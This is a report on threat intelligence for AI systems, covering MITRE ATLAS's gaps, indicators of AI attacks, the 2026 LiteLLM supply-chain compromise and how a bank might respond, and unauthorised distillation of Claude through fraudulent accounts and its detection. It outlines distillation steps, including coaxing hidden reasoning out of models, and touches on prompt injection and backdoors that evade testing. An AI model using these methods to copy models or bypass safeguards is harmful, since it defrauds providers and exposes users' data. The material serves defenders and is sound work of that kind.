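Secondary accounts often omit these distinctions. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as "real attacks on real systems", but its opening example is a Microsoft test. CoSAI wrote in 2025 that ATLAS documents more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", but the maturity labels don't support that claim. A security team that reads such a summary and skips the labels could spend its budget defending against an attack that has worked only in a laboratory.

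### Whether ATLAS helps defenders act

CoSAI also complained in July 2025 that ATLAS catalogues attacks but lacks the defensive playbooks that make ATT&CK useful in practice. A playbook explains step by step how to detect an attack and respond to it.

The complaint needed some qualification even when it was made. Three months earlier, Kressel and colleagues had linked many ATLAS techniques to security controls in a standard US government catalogue and written questions for assessors to ask about each. Their work helps an organisation prepare for an attack but is less useful during one.

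MITRE has since added mitigations, and its OpenClaw report links them to individual techniques. MITRE has also worked on a different kind of playbook. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that imitate an attack so that a company can test its defences, starting with prompt injection against a company chatbot. In May 2026 MITRE still planned to release the code publicly.

ATLAS lacks the detection guidance that ATT&CK provides. For company networks, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 44 mitigations in ATT&CK, not many more than the 35 in ATLAS. But it also lists 703 detection strategies, about one for every technique and sub-technique, and 1,770 analytics, which describe more specifically what to search for in logs. The published counts for ATLAS include nothing comparable. A mitigation such as "Generative AI Guardrails" names a type of defence without specifying which log entry should raise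 an alarm.

CoSAI's criticism therefore still largely holds for detection and response, but it is out of date if it means that ATLAS offers defenders nothing. CoSAI's own paper fills a little of the gap. When a model starts leaking data or obeying malicious prompts, the paper advises the team to restrict access to the model's API, filter sensitive data out of its answers, and save the prompts and answers for investigators.

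### Indicators that carry over and indicators that are new

A technique describes how an attack works, while an indicator is a trace that a particular attack leaves. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange in Poland reviewed what threat intelligence for AI should contain. They conclude that some familiar indicators still apply but that AI also needs its own, such as suspicious weights, unusual patterns in a dataset or altered training scripts.

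How long an indicator stays useful depends mainly on how cheaply the attacker can change the trace.

| Indicator | What the defender checks | When it loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Files on servers and hashes in the inventory | It identifies the same file indefinitely, but misses any altered copy |
| Network address | Connection logs | When the attacker moves, or someone else takes over the address |
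| Package version | Software lists in the inventory | When nobody runs that version any more |
| Prompt pattern | Logged prompts | When the attacker rewords the prompt |
| Coordinated account behaviour | Sign-ups, payments and usage across accounts | When the attacker changes the routine; a single account may last only until the provider closes it |
| Change in model behaviour | Earlier test results for the same model | When the owner retrains or replaces the model |

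Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce some real indicators of the familiar kind, including a list of SHA-1 hashes for four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories. The bank's inventory contains SHA-256 hashes, so a search for the listed hashes would find nothing even if the bank had one of the files. Someone would have to compute SHA-1 hashes of the bank's files first.

Another list gives four network addresses that researchers found while investigating malicious models from a single Hugging Face user. The last recorded attack from one address dates from December 2019, another was active for two days in October 2022, and the other two have no dates. Two of the addresses belong to a German hosting company and could now be in use by a different customer. One belongs to a Sri Lankan education and research network. If the bank blocked all four, it might keep out more researchers than attackers.

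Package versions last longer. A library release that contains malicious code will always be dangerous, and a computer that has not been updated for two years may still run it.

The new indicators require more judgement. CoSAI states that traditional indicators do not apply to prompt injection, because the attack uses ordinary language. A team has to compare prompts across many sessions and check whether the model's behaviour changed at the same time. A filter for one exact phrase fails once the attacker uses a synonym. A filter based on the phrase's purpose, such as getting the model to reveal its system prompt, will work for longer but will also catch some innocent questions.

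Account behaviour can reveal an attack even when no single account looks suspicious. Suppose 500 customers each ask the bank's assistant 40 questions in a month. If all 500 registered in the same week and their questions barely overlap, someone may have divided a list of 20,000 questions between them. The bank can notice this only by analysing the accounts together. Other companies can use a description of the pattern, but the account names would mean nothing to them.

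To detect changes in a model's behaviour, a defender needs a record of how it normally behaves. The bank kept the results of its pre-launch tests and can run the same questions again. A sudden drop in correct answers would call for an investigation, though a harmless update could also cause the drop. The tests would probably not reveal a backdoor, since the questions are unlikely to contain its trigger.

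### Finding altered copies

A search for an ordinary hash misses altered copies, so Krawczyk and colleagues propose similarity hashes, which change only a little when the file changes a little. Some of these methods, such as TLSH and LZJD, come from malware research. Another method, deep hashing, extracts features of a model, such as its architecture and patterns in its weights, and encodes them as a string of ones and zeros. Software then compares two models by counting the positions where their strings differ (the Hamming distance).

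If the digits behaved like coin tosses, the 64-digit strings of two unrelated models would differ in about 32 places on average. A difference of only three would strongly suggest that the models are related. The defender has to choose a cut-off loose enough to catch altered copies but strict enough that staff don't waste time on false alarms.

The survey presents this mostly as a direction for research. Near matches are also harder to interpret for models, because a backdoored model may closely resemble the clean model the attacker made it from. If the bank finds a near match to a known bad file, the two are probably related, but the bank's file may be the clean original. The bank would need the model's lineage in its inventory, and probably some tests, to tell which one it has.

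### How good the sources are

Krawczyk and colleagues also assessed the public collections that a defender might use, and consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported record of alleged harms from AI, contained 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Many involved no attacker, such as one in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Entries generally include the date, the operator and who was harmed, but optional fields such as the attacker's intent are often empty.

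The AI Vulnerability Database sounds closer to what a security team wants, but it is small. Its public site lists 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. One of the 2025 reports describes a model that rated the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This is a real fault, but a security team would not handle it as an attack.

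Collections of malicious prompts vary even more. The survey repeats HiddenLayer's ratings of several. HiddenLayer doesn't recommend the largest collection the survey describes, which has 602,000 samples, because it has no labels and covers a narrow range of attacks. It does recommend a set of 5,000 labelled samples. For malicious model files, the survey finds few documented cases and very limited coverage, so the bank can't conclude much if its own model isn't on such lists.

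### From a report to an action

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported in November 2025 that attackers were again exploiting Ray. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, the security company that uncovered the earlier campaign. Suppose the bank fine-tunes its assistant on rented machines that run Ray.

The bank's analyst first collects the facts that someone could act on. The attackers were using a software flaw, CVE-2023-48022, to take over groups of machines and add them to a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A CVE number is the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, so the analyst can use it to search for this one elsewhere. The attackers managed their operation through GitLab, a widely used site for storing code.

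Next she validates the report. Oligo has an interest in drawing attention to threats, and the ATLAS record of the earlier campaign is not independent confirmation because it also rests on Oligo's discovery. But the bank can test the central claim itself. An engineer tries to send a harmless job to the bank's Ray machines from outside the network, without a password. If the job runs, the bank is exposed, regardless of who the attackers are.

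Before that, somebody has to know from the inventory that the bank uses Ray. The sample record for the assistant lists the software that runs the live system, but the bank uses Ray only for fine-tuning, so a search of that record would find nothing. A search would find Ray only if the inventory also covered the machines used for training. A vulnerability scan might miss the flaw too. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains that scans had omitted it because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature.

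If the bank finds an exposed machine, it cuts off access from the internet and looks for jobs that no employee submitted. It then replaces any passwords and keys stored on the machine and compares the hash of the fine-tuned weights with the one in its records. The analyst writes down what she found, even if she found nothing, so that a colleague who reads about Ray the following month does not have to start again.

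Software can do part of this work. MITRE offers the ATLAS data in STIX, a common format for exchanging threat intelligence that security tools can read automatically. Someone at the bank still has to decide whether a report is credible and whether the bank can do without the machine while it is stopped.

### Who shares what

Oligo published its findings, but many victims of an attack would rather not publish theirs. Several organizations encourage them to share what they know in a more limited way.

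MITRE has run an AI incident-sharing scheme since October 2024. Organisations report attacks on their AI systems through a website, and MITRE passes anonymised details to participants. In February 2026, MITRE asked readers of its OpenClaw investigation to report ongoing incidents to the scheme.

CISA issued its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies can voluntarily tell the US government about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, what details to include, and how CISA may share that information.

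The US government also plans an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Many industries already have such a centre, where companies exchange warnings, and banks have had one since 1999. The White House proposed the AI centre in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, and its intended users are operators of critical infrastructure. It could be the most useful of these schemes for the bank, which runs AI but does not develop it from scratch.

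The Frontier Model Forum serves the developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. Because the exchange is among members, the bank would learn of a problem only if a member chose to warn its customers or the public.

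### Obstacles to sharing

AI developers compete with one another, and competition law restricts what competitors may agree on. If several developers share descriptions of suspicious accounts and then all refuse the same customers, this could look like a boycott. Companies may therefore withhold these descriptions even when sharing them would be lawful.

In the US, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further and created an antitrust exemption for sharing threat indicators for security purposes. But Congress wrote the act with ordinary computer attacks in mind, and a lawyer could reasonably be unsure whether it covers a list of manipulative prompts or a pattern of heavy use by paying customers. The act also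 lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it, so companies have to check that it is in force before they share.

Confidentiality is the other common reason organizations don't report attacks. The best evidence of an attack on the bank's assistant would be the logged conversations, which contain customers' financial details. The bank might also fear bad publicity, or that a full account would help the next attacker. It can reduce these risks by removing names, describing the pattern of the attack instead of sharing the conversations, and marking how widely recipients may share the information. But each step has a drawback. For example, if a report to MITRE omits the model's name and version to protect the victim, other users of that model cannot match the warning to their inventories.

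Even a willing company may struggle to say which model has the fault. Krawczyk and colleagues note that AI has no widely accepted standard for categorising its weaknesses, whereas ordinary software has CVE numbers. These numbers work for the software around a model, such as Ray, although the dispute over Ray's flaw undermined much of the benefit. They work less well for a backdoor in a model's weights, because people rename, compress and fine-tune models, and the backdoor may survive in every version.

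Existing identifiers each cover part of the problem. An ATLAS number identifies the method of attack, and a hash identifies one exact file. The AI Vulnerability Database numbers its entries but has too few to serve as a general register. Until there is a common scheme, a useful warning about a flawed model has to include the developer, the model's name and version, the hash and its algorithm, and any parent model.

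## Using both when a component is compromised

A package name and version number identify ordinary software exactly, so a warning about it should be easy to match to an inventory. In March 2026, criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free package that many AI systems use. Months later, some organisations that had installed one may still not have known that it had copied their passwords and keys.

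### What LiteLLM does in an AI system

LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests from an organisation's programs to OpenAI, Anthropic or other AI model providers and returns the answers. It also controls what each user may do and tracks costs, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains. To forward requests, it stores the organisation's key for each provider, so anyone who takes over the gateway can run up bills with all of them.

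LiteLLM has 97 million downloads a month, according to ITPro, but many users never chose it because other AI software installs it automatically. The security company Check Point, which found two unrelated flaws in LiteLLM, warned that many organisations would not know they were exposed, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*.

### From release to removal

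The attack began with Trivy, a popular scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for known flaws. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a compromised version of Trivy, which LiteLLM's build system installed automatically, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), acknowledge that they had not fixed ("pinned") the exact version of Trivy to install. They had also kept their long-lived publishing credentials where every step of the build could read them.

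The attackers used those credentials to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. LiteLLM's source code stayed clean, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with it.

| 24 March, UTC | Hours after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | 0:00 | Attackers upload version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | 0:13 | Attackers upload version 1.82.8 |
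| 10:58 | 0:19 | A laptop at the company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:40 | 1:01 | The laptop's owner identifies the malware |
| 11:58 | 1:19 | He reports it to PyPI |
| 12:02 | 1:23 | FutureSearch publishes a warning |
| About 13:11 | 2:32 | PyPI blocks downloads of the package |
| By 16:00 | 5:21 | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |

The discovery was partly luck, because a mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the laptop was running 11,000 processes and froze. Without the mistake, the malicious versions might have stayed up for much longer. The laptop's owner, Callum McMahon, investigated with the coding agent Claude Code, which at first told him that the strange processes were not malware. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* includes the transcript.

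Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM releases stayed up. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, which news reports were still repeating in August. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and NHS Digital gives a later end time, 13:38. The 40-minute figure cannot be right, because McMahon downloaded a fresh malicious copy at 11:58, more than an hour after the attackers uploaded it.

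A defender who relied on the 40-minute figure when searching old logs would stop at 11:19 and miss nearly two hours of downloads. LiteLLM more sensibly tells users to check everything up to 16:00. But the search scripts on the same page stop at 12:44 by default, so someone who changed only the date would still miss what PyPI counts as the last 27 minutes.

The warning was also hard to confirm. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that by 13:03 someone using the owner's account had closed the public discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots had flooded it with spam. One user in *liteLLM compromised?*, a Python forum thread, saw only the older version 1.82.6 on the download page and asked whether the report was true.

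### What the attackers took

The malware searched each machine for credentials, including cloud keys, database passwords and server login keys, and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 did this whenever Python started, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM. The malware did not look for models or training data, but the stolen credentials could later give the attackers access to those assets.

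PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, about three times the early figure of over 40,000 in InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). One company can download a package hundreds of times a day, so neither figure shows how many victims there were. In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files. It traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines, which assemble and test software automatically, to 2,488 corporate domains, an average of about 48 per domain. Another company, CloudSEK, also counted about 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that it had not confirmed any breaches. Help Net Security reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont checked the data with several victims and found it genuine. There is good evidence that the attackers stole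 a large number of credentials, but much less evidence of what anyone did with them.

The best-known victim is Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Mercor confirmed a breach and linked it to LiteLLM. Lapsus$, a group that extorts companies by threatening to publish their data, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes from Mercor and posted samples, including internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that Mercor had not confirmed that the data was genuine, or how much there was. Infobae's *Hackers roban datos de voz y reconocimiento facial en startup de reclutamiento* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed how the LiteLLM attack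 and the Lapsus$ data were connected.

It is even less certain what Mercor's customers lost. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests that the breach may have exposed how leading developers train their models, which could be worth more to a competitor than the contractors' personal details. Fortune attributes the claim about customers' datasets and projects to unconfirmed reports online. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), but a careful customer would do that whether or not it had lost anything. By 23 April, Mercor also faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, whose claims it called speculative.

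### The first day at the bank

Suppose the bank tests its assistant several times a day on a build machine. The test software uses LiteLLM to send the same questions to the assistant and to a commercial model, so staff can compare the answers. It does not pin LiteLLM's version, and at 11:45 on 24 March it installs 1.82.8. An analyst reads FutureSearch's warning at 12:30.

| Question | Inventory entry | The bank's answer |
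|---|---|---|
| Which systems use LiteLLM? | Software list, including indirect dependencies | The assistant's test software |
| Did any of them install a bad version? | Version and whether it is pinned, then the installation log | Not pinned; 1.82.8 at 11:45 |
| Who can stop the machine? | Owner | The AI platform team |
| Which credentials could the malware read? | Credentials held by each system | Keys to the commercial model, the weights and the customer chats |
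| What could an attacker do with them? | Links between assets and the access each key gives | Run up bills, copy or replace the weights, read the chats |
| How bad would that be? | Data sensitivity and model lineage | The chats contain financial details, and the weights may retain some of them |
| Has anyone replaced the weights? | Recorded hash | No, the hash still matches |

The fourth question is the most urgent, and the bank can answer it only because it added a credentials field that the G7's elements lack. The bank also needed an entry for the test software, because LiteLLM is not part of the live assistant.

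The platform team disconnects the machine and saves a copy of its disk for investigators. Nobody should start Python on it, even to check which version is installed. McMahon set off the malware a second time just by reopening his code editor.

Next the team replaces the three keys, working from a clean machine and starting with the key to the chats. Deleting LiteLLM would not be enough, because a copied key works until its owner cancels it, as CloudSEK's researchers point out in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever*. The team then tries each old key to make sure it fails. This check takes minutes, but even large companies seem to skip it. According to Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), one of the biggest American technology companies told Beaumont in August that it had replaced its stolen credentials long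 before, but he tested them and nearly all still worked.

Finally, the analyst checks the logs of the model provider, the weight store and the chat store for use of the old keys since 11:45. Only these logs can show whether somebody copied the weights, because copying a file does not change its hash.

A second attack on LiteLLM gives an idea of how much time a defender has. On 21 October 2026 an attacker published another malicious version, 1.107.0, at about 11:40 UTC, and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A defender who learned of the attack when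 LiteLLM did would have had roughly three hours to replace the credentials before the attacker tried them.

### The same day without a record

Without an inventory, the analyst has to ask every department whether it uses LiteLLM. Similarly, *Security Alert*, from Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC), asked users to work out for themselves whether they had installed the package during the dangerous hours. A shared facility may have little choice, since its users install their own software. But the answers depend on what users know, and someone whose software installed LiteLLM indirectly could honestly answer no.

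The bank can skip the questions and replace every credential on every machine that might have run Python that day. That works if the team finds them all, but it takes longer and can break systems that still use the old keys. An organisation with a good record may do this anyway. After the October attack, LiteLLM traced the credentials it believed the attacker could have reached, then began cancelling all its others. In that case the record mainly helps the team decide what to replace first, such as the key to the customer chats before the key to a test calendar.

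The bank also can't count on someone else to tell it. Hudson Rock found that many of the stolen files contained passwords that appeared to work but no company name, email address or server name to identify the owner. In another file, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, while the server names pointed to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

A developer that used Mercor could list it in an inventory as the source of certain datasets, but would be unlikely to list the software on Mercor's machines, so searching the inventory for LiteLLM would find nothing. Once Mercor announced the breach, the inventory could show which datasets and projects Mercor had worked on and which of the developer's credentials Mercor held.

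### What an inventory would not have prevented

The bank's machine installed the malware 17 minutes before the first public warning. Pinning LiteLLM to an older version could have prevented this, though no record could have. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. McMahon's own project had pinned an old version and was safe, but his laptop downloaded the malware through a code editor add-on that also used LiteLLM. An inventory that covered only projects would have wrongly listed him as unaffected, so the bank should search installation logs even when its records show no match.

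PyPI also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. This would have avoided all three malicious versions, but waiting also delays repairs, such as the LiteLLM release that fixed Check Point's two flaws. PyPI therefore advises organisations to install urgent security updates without waiting.

Recorded hashes would not have exposed the malicious packages either. In version 1.82.8, the package's own contents list included the malicious file with its correct hash. After March, LiteLLM began signing its releases and restricted who could approve them, yet the October attacker still produced signed malicious packages, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes. The official Docker images, ready-to-run copies of the software, had been safe in March because they used pinned versions. In October they contained the malware too, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM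 hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A bank that had noted "official image, not affected" in March would have had to check again in October.

The October attack also began with a leak LiteLLM already knew about. In May an employee accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but Wang (2026) admits in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to get into the tool, where they found a credential that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The March attack began similarly. Xakep reports that Trivy's developers had discovered an earlier break-in but replaced only some of their credentials, which left TeamPCP with the access it used to reach LiteLLM. An inventory entry for an exposed key should therefore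 stay open until someone has tried the old key and confirmed that it no longer works.

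## Copying a model through its answers

A thief with a stolen API key can send a commercial model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that services reselling access to the Claude models without permission often run on keys stolen from companies. The bank could therefore end up paying for someone else's training data through the key it lost to the LiteLLM malware.

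Unauthorised distillation is training a model on another model's answers in breach of the provider's terms. American developers, and later the US government, have accused Chinese companies of doing this since late 2024 through many millions of requests, almost any one of which could have come from an honest customer.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models.

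The teacher's owner can usually train a student with fewer answers than an outsider needs. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next word and then choosing one. When asked for the capital of Australia, the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08. The owner can train the student to match all these probabilities, so the student also learns that Sydney is the most likely mistake. An outsider usually sees only the word "Canberra", so the student learns less from each answer.

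An outsider's project has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. They cover something the student does badly, such as finding errors in long programs.
2. Collect the answers, preferably with the reasoning. If the answer to a problem is 17, the number alone teaches the student little, while twenty lines of working show it how to get there. Developers call this working the chain of thought, and most hide or summarise it, so distillers look for ways to make the model write it out.
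3. Clean the collection. Software can run the code or check the sums and discard wrong answers. It can discard refusals too.
4. Train the student. The training software adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce each collected answer, word by word.

Copying a model this way can take only a few thousand answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and having a smaller OpenAI model translate them. This produced 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The Straits Times published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

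A distiller can also use the teacher to score the student's answers. The student attempts a problem several times, for example eight, and the teacher scores each attempt against a list of criteria. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's wording and may find a solution that the teacher never wrote. But every new attempt needs a new score, so the distiller has to stop if they lose access to the teacher, whereas stored answers can be reused to train other students. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) describes a variant in which the distiller asks the teacher to explain its scores in full, and so collects reasoning about what makes an answer good.

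The Forum, whose members include the companies that complain about distillation, concedes that each of these methods has benign uses. For example, a company testing its own chatbot may well use a stronger model to grade the answers.

### The accusations

The first suspicions concerned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost about $6 million to train. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

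Three American developers published further accounts of this kind of copying in February 2026. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Most of the requests involved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Users of the accounts attributed to DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write harmless replies to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks these replies were meant to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics.

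OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google blamed "commercially motivated" actors without naming them, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, and described one attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's September report gave still higher figures and covered seven Chinese developers.

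| Developer and its models | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | None | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu, or Z.AI (GLM) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
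| Xiaomi (MiMo) | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total | | |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, also has no total. Anthropic reports that it bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in May and early June. If both are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. That is more than 2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either Alibaba's use more than tripled or Anthropic later traced more accounts to it.

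### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Some of these exchanges came from customers who had never chosen to use Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded requests for its own Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of them for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude to produce training data.

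The forwarded requests contained company code, working passwords and personal details. One engineer at a large state-owned Chinese company exposed several other firms' credentials. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that their requests were being forwarded. Anthropic had to examine the requests to describe them in this detail.

An inventory would not have helped these customers. A company that listed "Kimi, by Moonshot" had recorded what it bought, but another company's model was processing its requests and another country's provider was receiving its data. The customer had no file to hash, so it had to rely on the supplier's honesty.

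The table counts a forwarded request as an exchange even if the answer never reached a training set, so its figures measure traffic and are an upper limit on the training examples obtained through those accounts.

### Finding the accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which are used to distil its model. It builds a detector that catches 99 per cent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

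| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,980 flagged accounts, 990 are distilling, or about 9 per cent. If the provider bans every flagged account, it will ban about ten honest customers for each distiller. The detector is very good by ordinary standards, but honest accounts outnumber distilling ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate flags many honest customers. If the detector flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest accounts, about half of the flagged accounts would still be honest.

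Defenders therefore look at groups of accounts, such as 50 that share a payment card or always start work at the same minute. If the accounts are honest and the detector's mistakes are independent, it will flag an average of one account for every two groups of this size. If all 50 are distilling, it will flag 49 or 50. It is practically impossible for a group to get 40 flags by chance.

The calculation fails when honest accounts resemble each other. If fifty students do the same exercise on accounts their university pays for, they share a payment method, a timetable and a prompt, and the detector may flag them all as a group. A person still has to review the flagged accounts before acting.

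Anthropic's figures show how little a single account can reveal. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. Moonshot spread the customer requests it forwarded over 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day for each. Alibaba's accounts were easier to notice. At the peak, more than 3,500 of them sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, or roughly one every 100 seconds per account, day and night. A person typing could not keep up that rate, although a company's software might.

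The content of prompts also helps reveal copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all on the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, lists warning signs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, they include uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once, and sudden changes in identifying data across a pool of accounts. The agencies found no entry in MITRE ATLAS for the resale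 of access.

Anthropic's detectors cannot pick up a sale between two other parties. SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, and those conversations may have come from ordinary users who did not know they were being recorded.

### Working out who is behind them

Finding a group of suspicious accounts doesn't identify the company that benefits, because proxy services sit between the two and one service can have many customers. Anthropic found a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that a congressional committee also found that Chinese users had kept their access through intermediaries who resold it after American developers tightened their controls.

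Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence" by comparing network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

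An investigator would want this sort of evidence, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and argues that distillation strengthens the case for limits on chip exports to China. There is little corroboration from elsewhere. Eight researchers from seven institutions published work implicating Moonshot's Kimi and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*. OpenAI has also linked people associated with Moonshot to an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

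The totals for each company are less certain than the overall picture. Anthropic found that some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic has to decide which exchanges belong to which company, and outsiders can't check how it divides them.

### Countermeasures and their cost to honest users

The proxy services expect their accounts to be banned. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and remove all its accounts together. It also asks some users to prove their identity. This makes new accounts harder to create, but honest customers may have to provide a passport to keep their access.

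Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning before showing it, and recent versions limit how new accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation. The summaries leave out many of the intermediate steps that a student model would learn from, and that an honest developer would use to find out why the model made a mistake.

The agencies recommend going further. For suspected distillers, a provider could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style of answers, or quietly switch the account to a weaker model. For confirmed distillers, it could alter the answers without telling them. Secrecy matters because a distiller who knows the answers are bad will throw them away and open new accounts.

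But in the worked example, a provider that quietly gave worse answers to every flagged account would give them to 9,990 honest customers and 990 distillers. The bank could be one of those honest customers, because its test software sends the same questions to a commercial model several times a day, at all hours. Its staff would see the answers get worse and have no way of knowing why, whereas if the provider banned the bank, they would at least know there was a decision to appeal.

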